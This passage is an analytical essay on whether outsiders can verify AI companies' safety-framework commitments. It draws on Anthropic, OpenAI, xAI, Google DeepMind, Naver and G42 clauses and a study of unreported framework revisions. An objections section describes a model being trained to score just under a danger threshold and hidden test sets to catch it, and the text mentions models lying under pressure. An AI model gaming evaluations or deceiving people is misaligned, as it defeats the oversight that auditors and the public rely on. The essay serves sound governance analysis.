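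Outsiders have much less evidence for judging the expected doubling. Even with Anthropic's data on progress up to mid-July, METR thought a crossing was plausible, while most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking there had been none. A forecast is even harder to check, and Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for those models but couldn't describe them after Anthropic's redactions. Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic made the decision, but they can't tell whether it was right or whether the company should have made it in July.

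It is unclear whether the decision triggered a deadline. If it counts as a determination that an internal model is much riskier, Anthropic's 30-day limit requires an analysis by 10 December 2026 at the latest. But Anthropic could argue that it has made no determination about any particular internal model, so no deadline applies. It has said that further reports will follow but has not given a date.

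## What makes a disclosure checkable by outsiders

A promise can include an exact deadline and still be impossible to check. Anthropic's 30-day deadline starts only when Anthropic decides that an internal model is much riskier, so outsiders can't tell whether the 30 days have begun.

Many of the important promises in the frameworks are what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, in which a model reaching a set threshold triggers a specific response. To check one, someone outside the company has to be able to answer three questions:

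1. Did the condition occur?
2. Did the company do what it had promised to do?
3. Was that enough to meet the standard the company had set?

Outsiders can check a promise to the extent that they can tell whether its condition occurred, whether the company acted, and whether it did enough. Tarn, an invented company, promises that if testers using its model break into a replica waterworks on more than 40% of attempts, it will add a filter before release that brings the rate below 10%. If Tarn publishes a 50% result and customers run into the filter, outsiders know that the condition occurred and that Tarn acted. Without the success rate measured with the filter on, they don't know whether the filter brought the rate below 10%.

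"Enough" here means enough by Tarn's own standard. Whether 10% is a safe limit is a separate question. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) separates the two by asking whether following a framework would keep risk acceptable, whether the company will follow it, and whether third parties can vouch for either.

### Checkable, strict and transparent

A weak promise can be easy to check. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic promises that by 15 January 2027 it will publish either a proposal on how policymakers could target the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to. Anyone can check on 16 January whether it published either one, but Anthropic can keep the promise with a short explanation.

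A demanding commitment can be hard for outsiders to check. At one of its security levels, G42 wants theft of a model's weights to be "highly unlikely" even by state-sponsored attackers, but outsiders can't inspect the defences. A year without a reported theft could mean that the security is excellent, that nobody tried to steal the weights, or that a theft went undetected.

A company can publish a lot about its promises without making them checkable. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions and examined whether each company's own account of a revision identified the changes to its commitments. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its commitments in version 3.0, but its account did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes Zhu counted in that revision. For 27 of those 58, it didn't mention the relevant group of commitments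 at all.

Across the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, companies that listed more separate changes tended to omit fewer (a rank correlation of -0.58). The length of the account was much more weakly correlated with omissions (-0.24). Eight revisions are too few to rely much on either figure, but the pattern makes sense, since a company can easily write a page of reasoning about a theme without mentioning the individual promises under it.

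### The features that help

| Feature | What it helps an outsider establish | What the outsider needs besides the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable condition | Whether the condition occurred | A published result or access to the model |
| Test named in advance | Whether the condition occurred and whether the response was enough | A published result or access to the test |
| Dated or countable trigger | Whether the condition occurred | A calendar or a public count |
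| Named decision-maker | Who had to act | An auditor, to confirm what that person decided |
| Duty to publish the result | Whether the company acted | Nothing, if the duty has a deadline |
| Past versions, with reasons for changes | Which promise applied at the time | Nothing |
| Outside access to unpublished evidence | Whether the company acted and did enough | An auditor or regulator |
| Consequence for breach | Nothing directly | A regulator or court |

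Alaga and colleagues offer a useful standard for a measurable condition, which is that any two readers of a commitment should agree on what the company has to do. OpenAI's clause on "High" cyber models did not meet this standard, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

xAI provides the clearest case for naming tests and thresholds early. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the cyberattack thresholds in the company's draft framework, and that the final framework, published a month later, omitted them. Outsiders could spot this sequence without xAI's help because the thresholds were public before the results. The sequence doesn't show that Grok 4 was dangerous or that xAI dropped the thresholds because of it.

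Outsiders can check a deadline only if they can see when the period starts, as they can with "within 30 days of release". A duty to publish also gives them something to check when the work itself is private. If Tarn promises to test every quarter and to publish a report within 30 days of the quarter's end, and no report has appeared by day 31, outsiders know it has broken a promise, even if they can't tell whether it skipped the test or only the report.

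Naming the decision-maker is less useful and won't improve a bad decision. But it gives employees, journalists and regulators a person to ask, and it makes it harder for a company to say later that the person who gave approval had no authority to do so.

Without the old versions of a framework, nobody can establish what the company promised. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file with a changed text at the same web address or under the same version label, without adding a new identifier. Two of those changes were material. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework includes an itemised list of changes covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list against them.

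Outsiders can check a revised framework more easily when the company lists its changes than when it only gives reasons for them. By Zhu's strict count, companies' accounts failed to identify 64% of material changes, and they missed weakened commitments more often (70%) than strengthened ones (52%). A few paragraphs about themes could satisfy California's duty to justify changes, or the changelog requirement in Europe's Code of Practice. Zhu wants the law to require a list of every material change and its direction instead. A marked-up copy provides most of this information. The one Anthropic published for version 3.1 showed all five material changes, while the prose notes beside it left out two.

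The 64% figure depends on some fine judgements. It includes, as unidentified, changes where the company names the right group of commitments but doesn't say what happened to them. Without those cases, the figure drops to 30%. Counting whole sections rather than single commitments gives 49%. Claude models did much of the coding under one researcher's direction, and no other person coded the changes independently. I trust the finding that companies leave out a lot, but treat the exact share as rough.

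Outsiders can make all the checks described so far using public documents and, in some cases, access to a released model. They cannot check disclosures about security, pauses in training or the monitoring of internal models this way, because the evidence never leaves the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for giving independent auditors deep, secure access to such evidence. The auditors would publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, as auditors in other industries already do.

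A penalty for breach doesn't help outsiders answer any of the three questions by itself, but it gives somebody the power to demand answers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that no forum exists in which companies must justify their safety decisions under their voluntary commitments. California's SB 53 created penalties, but *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, objects that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement then depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and fines won't deter much if breaches go undetected.

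### Six clauses against the three questions

The verdicts below assume an outsider who has only public documents and ordinary access to released models. They apply to the versions named, and Naver, xAI and Google DeepMind have since issued newer ones.

| Company and version | Clause, in short | Did the condition occur? | Did the company act? | Was it enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver, 2024 | Test every three months, or sooner after a sixfold gain in performance | Yes | Can't tell | Can't tell |
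| xAI, August 2025 | Dishonesty rate on the MASK test below 1 in 2 | Yes | Partly | Can't tell |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0, September 2025 | Approved safety case before release if a model adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| OpenAI, 2, April 2025 | Halt development at "Critical" until it has specified adequate safeguards | Partly | Partly | Can't tell |
| Anthropic, roadmap goal of February 2026 | By 1 January 2027, find jailbreaks at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them | Yes | Partly | Partly |
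| G42, February 2025 | External audit every year | Yes | Can't tell | Can't tell |

Naver's framework calls for testing every three months or when performance has grown sixfold. Outsiders can tell when three months have passed, but not when performance has reached that level. They can't check anything further, because the clause doesn't require Naver to publish the tests and sets no result that would count as too dangerous.

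**xAI's benchmark threshold.** If an xAI model lied under pressure 60% of the time, outsiders could find out by running the MASK benchmark, and they could see that xAI was still selling the model. But the sale wouldn't clearly break a promise, because xAI can decide that the benefits outweigh a bad score. xAI also doesn't say what it would do after a failed test, so outsiders would have no standard for judging its response.

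Outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed Google DeepMind's uplift threshold, because they can't calculate the expected harm the model adds. They also might not learn how the company responded, because an unnamed governance body approves the safety case and the company doesn't commit to publishing its evaluation results.

**OpenAI's halting clause.** As with Astra, outsiders depend on OpenAI to tell them that an unreleased model is "Critical" and which training runs have stopped, although they can use published test results to argue about the rating. The framework does not define what counts as adequate safeguards.

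The target date for Anthropic's roadmap goal is public, and *Previous goals*, an archive of old roadmap entries, preserves the goal's original wording. Anthropic reported completing the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. It had compared an automated system with the best human submission on eight questions for each of three generations of filters, 24 comparisons in all. The system won 23 and tied one, taking a day or two rather than weeks or months. These details are far more informative than a statement that the goal was achieved. But Anthropic ran the comparisons itself, and it also judged whether it had met the standard it set in February, that its own findings be "more substantial in aggregate".

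G42's audit promise specifies a period of one year, which is easy to measure, but doesn't include publishing the auditor's name or findings. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether G42 has kept the promise. An audit of compliance also wouldn't show whether the safeguards work.

Outsiders can easily check four of the six conditions, but they cannot fully see whether any of the six promised acts took place. Much of this would be easy to fix. Naver could commit to publishing each score within 30 days, and could state the score at which it will withhold a model and the lower score the model must reach with safeguards before release. Those additions would take two sentences and make all three questions answerable, at least for someone willing to trust Naver's scores. An auditor who reran a sample of the tests could reduce the need for that trust.

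### Objections to precision

*Companies will try to score just below the limit.* If Tarn must act when its testers succeed 40% of the time, its engineers may find a way to make the model score 39%. One answer is a safety margin, which Alaga and colleagues look for in a framework. If Tarn thinks the danger starts at 40%, it can act at 25%. A model trained to score 24% when its real rate is 35% would then avoid the limit but still be below the danger level. The margin fails if the training hides more than 15 points, so Tarn should also keep a second replica network that its engineers never see. A score of 24% on the known network and 41% on the hidden one would strongly suggest that training had lowered the first score. With a margin, Tarn will sometimes delay a model that was safe.

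Thresholds go out of date, which is a good argument for fixed review dates, such as the yearly reviews that Europe's Code and SB 53 both require. Alaga and colleagues suggest also naming points at which a company must update its framework before continuing development. Such a rule would have applied to OpenAI, whose first "Critical" model arrived before the framework update the company had expected to make.

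Some details would help attackers, but a company can report results without them. Anthropic published the score of its 24 comparisons without including any jailbreaks. When even a goal is too sensitive to publish, a company can share the full version with people who can object. Anthropic redacts parts of its public roadmap and gives the complete version to all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. None of them are outsiders, so sharing it with them doesn't replace a confidential review by an auditor who can publish answers to the three questions while keeping the evidence private.

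Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to lawsuits or fines, but argue that frameworks are supposed to provide this kind of accountability. I think that is right for promises about catastrophic risk, but it won't persuade a company's lawyers. They might be more open to precise goals that aren't binding. Anthropic's roadmap goals, for example, have dates and tests but aren't binding. Missing one hurts the company's reputation somewhat and probably has few other consequences. A company that fears liability therefore has a reason to make some goals non-binding, but little reason to make them vague.

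*Early numbers may be wrong.* Anthropic planned to finish the first phase of a project on extreme security by 15 May 2026, then moved the date to 30 September. It explained that it had shifted people to more urgent security work and had come to doubt whether isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. Outsiders learned more from the missed date and the explanation than they would have from a promise to work on security "as appropriate". A wrong threshold is more serious than a wrong date, since a model might do harm before anyone corrects it, but vague wording doesn't prevent that error. If Tarn promises to act on "significant" uplift, its managers can privately set the line at 25% one year and 60% the next, and outsiders won't know that they were wrong or that they changed their minds.

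Companies can also give numbers that are more precise than their knowledge supports, such as an exact figure for the yearly risk of catastrophe. They should be exact about things they can count, such as attempts, dates and success rates, and say when they are guessing about the rest.

### Learning and accountability

SaferAI concludes that the present frameworks suit learning better than accountability, but that conclusion leaves open which purpose they should serve. If they are meant for learning, much of their vagueness is defensible, because a company that doesn't yet know which safeguards work is being honest when it declines to specify them years ahead.

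GovAI's researchers, who preferred Anthropic's openness to a promise it wouldn't keep, lean towards this defence and warn the industry against settling too early on one approach. Mowshowitz is less patient in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He sympathises with a company that can't name every red line in advance but considers it a bad sign if it can't name any. He responds to Anthropic's promise to make a good argument for its decisions by writing, "They decide what is a good argument."

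The defence of flexibility seems sound to me for the parts of a framework that depend on immature science. A company might not know what level of uplift is dangerous, or how to show that a model has no hidden goals. But immature science doesn't explain a missing publication date, an unnamed committee or a deleted old version. A company can leave its thresholds provisional and still commit to naming the current test, publishing the score and listing what it changed.

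Companies would also learn more if they wrote down the result they expected and what they would do about a worse one, because they would find out when they were wrong.

The risk of this compromise is that outsiders could easily check whether a company followed its procedures but couldn't check how dangerous its models are. A company could publish every report on time and archive every version without ever stating what result would stop it from releasing a model. So I'd still want at least one measurable stopping condition for each major risk, marked as provisional if necessary, with an auditor to confirm the result.

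Anthropic's roadmap is flexible, but outsiders can still check some of its commitments. One goal, due on 1 October 2026, was to test more systematically whether Anthropic's models follow the principles it has published for them. As part of this, Anthropic promised to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments about its models' alignment and to run a check over a representative sample of training data. On 19 October it reported that it had done the red-teaming less extensively than intended. It had also stopped running the data check routinely, after finding that the check caught nothing its other reviews had missed. Anthropic lists the goal as "retired", but anyone who compares the July wording with the October update can see that the company partly missed it.
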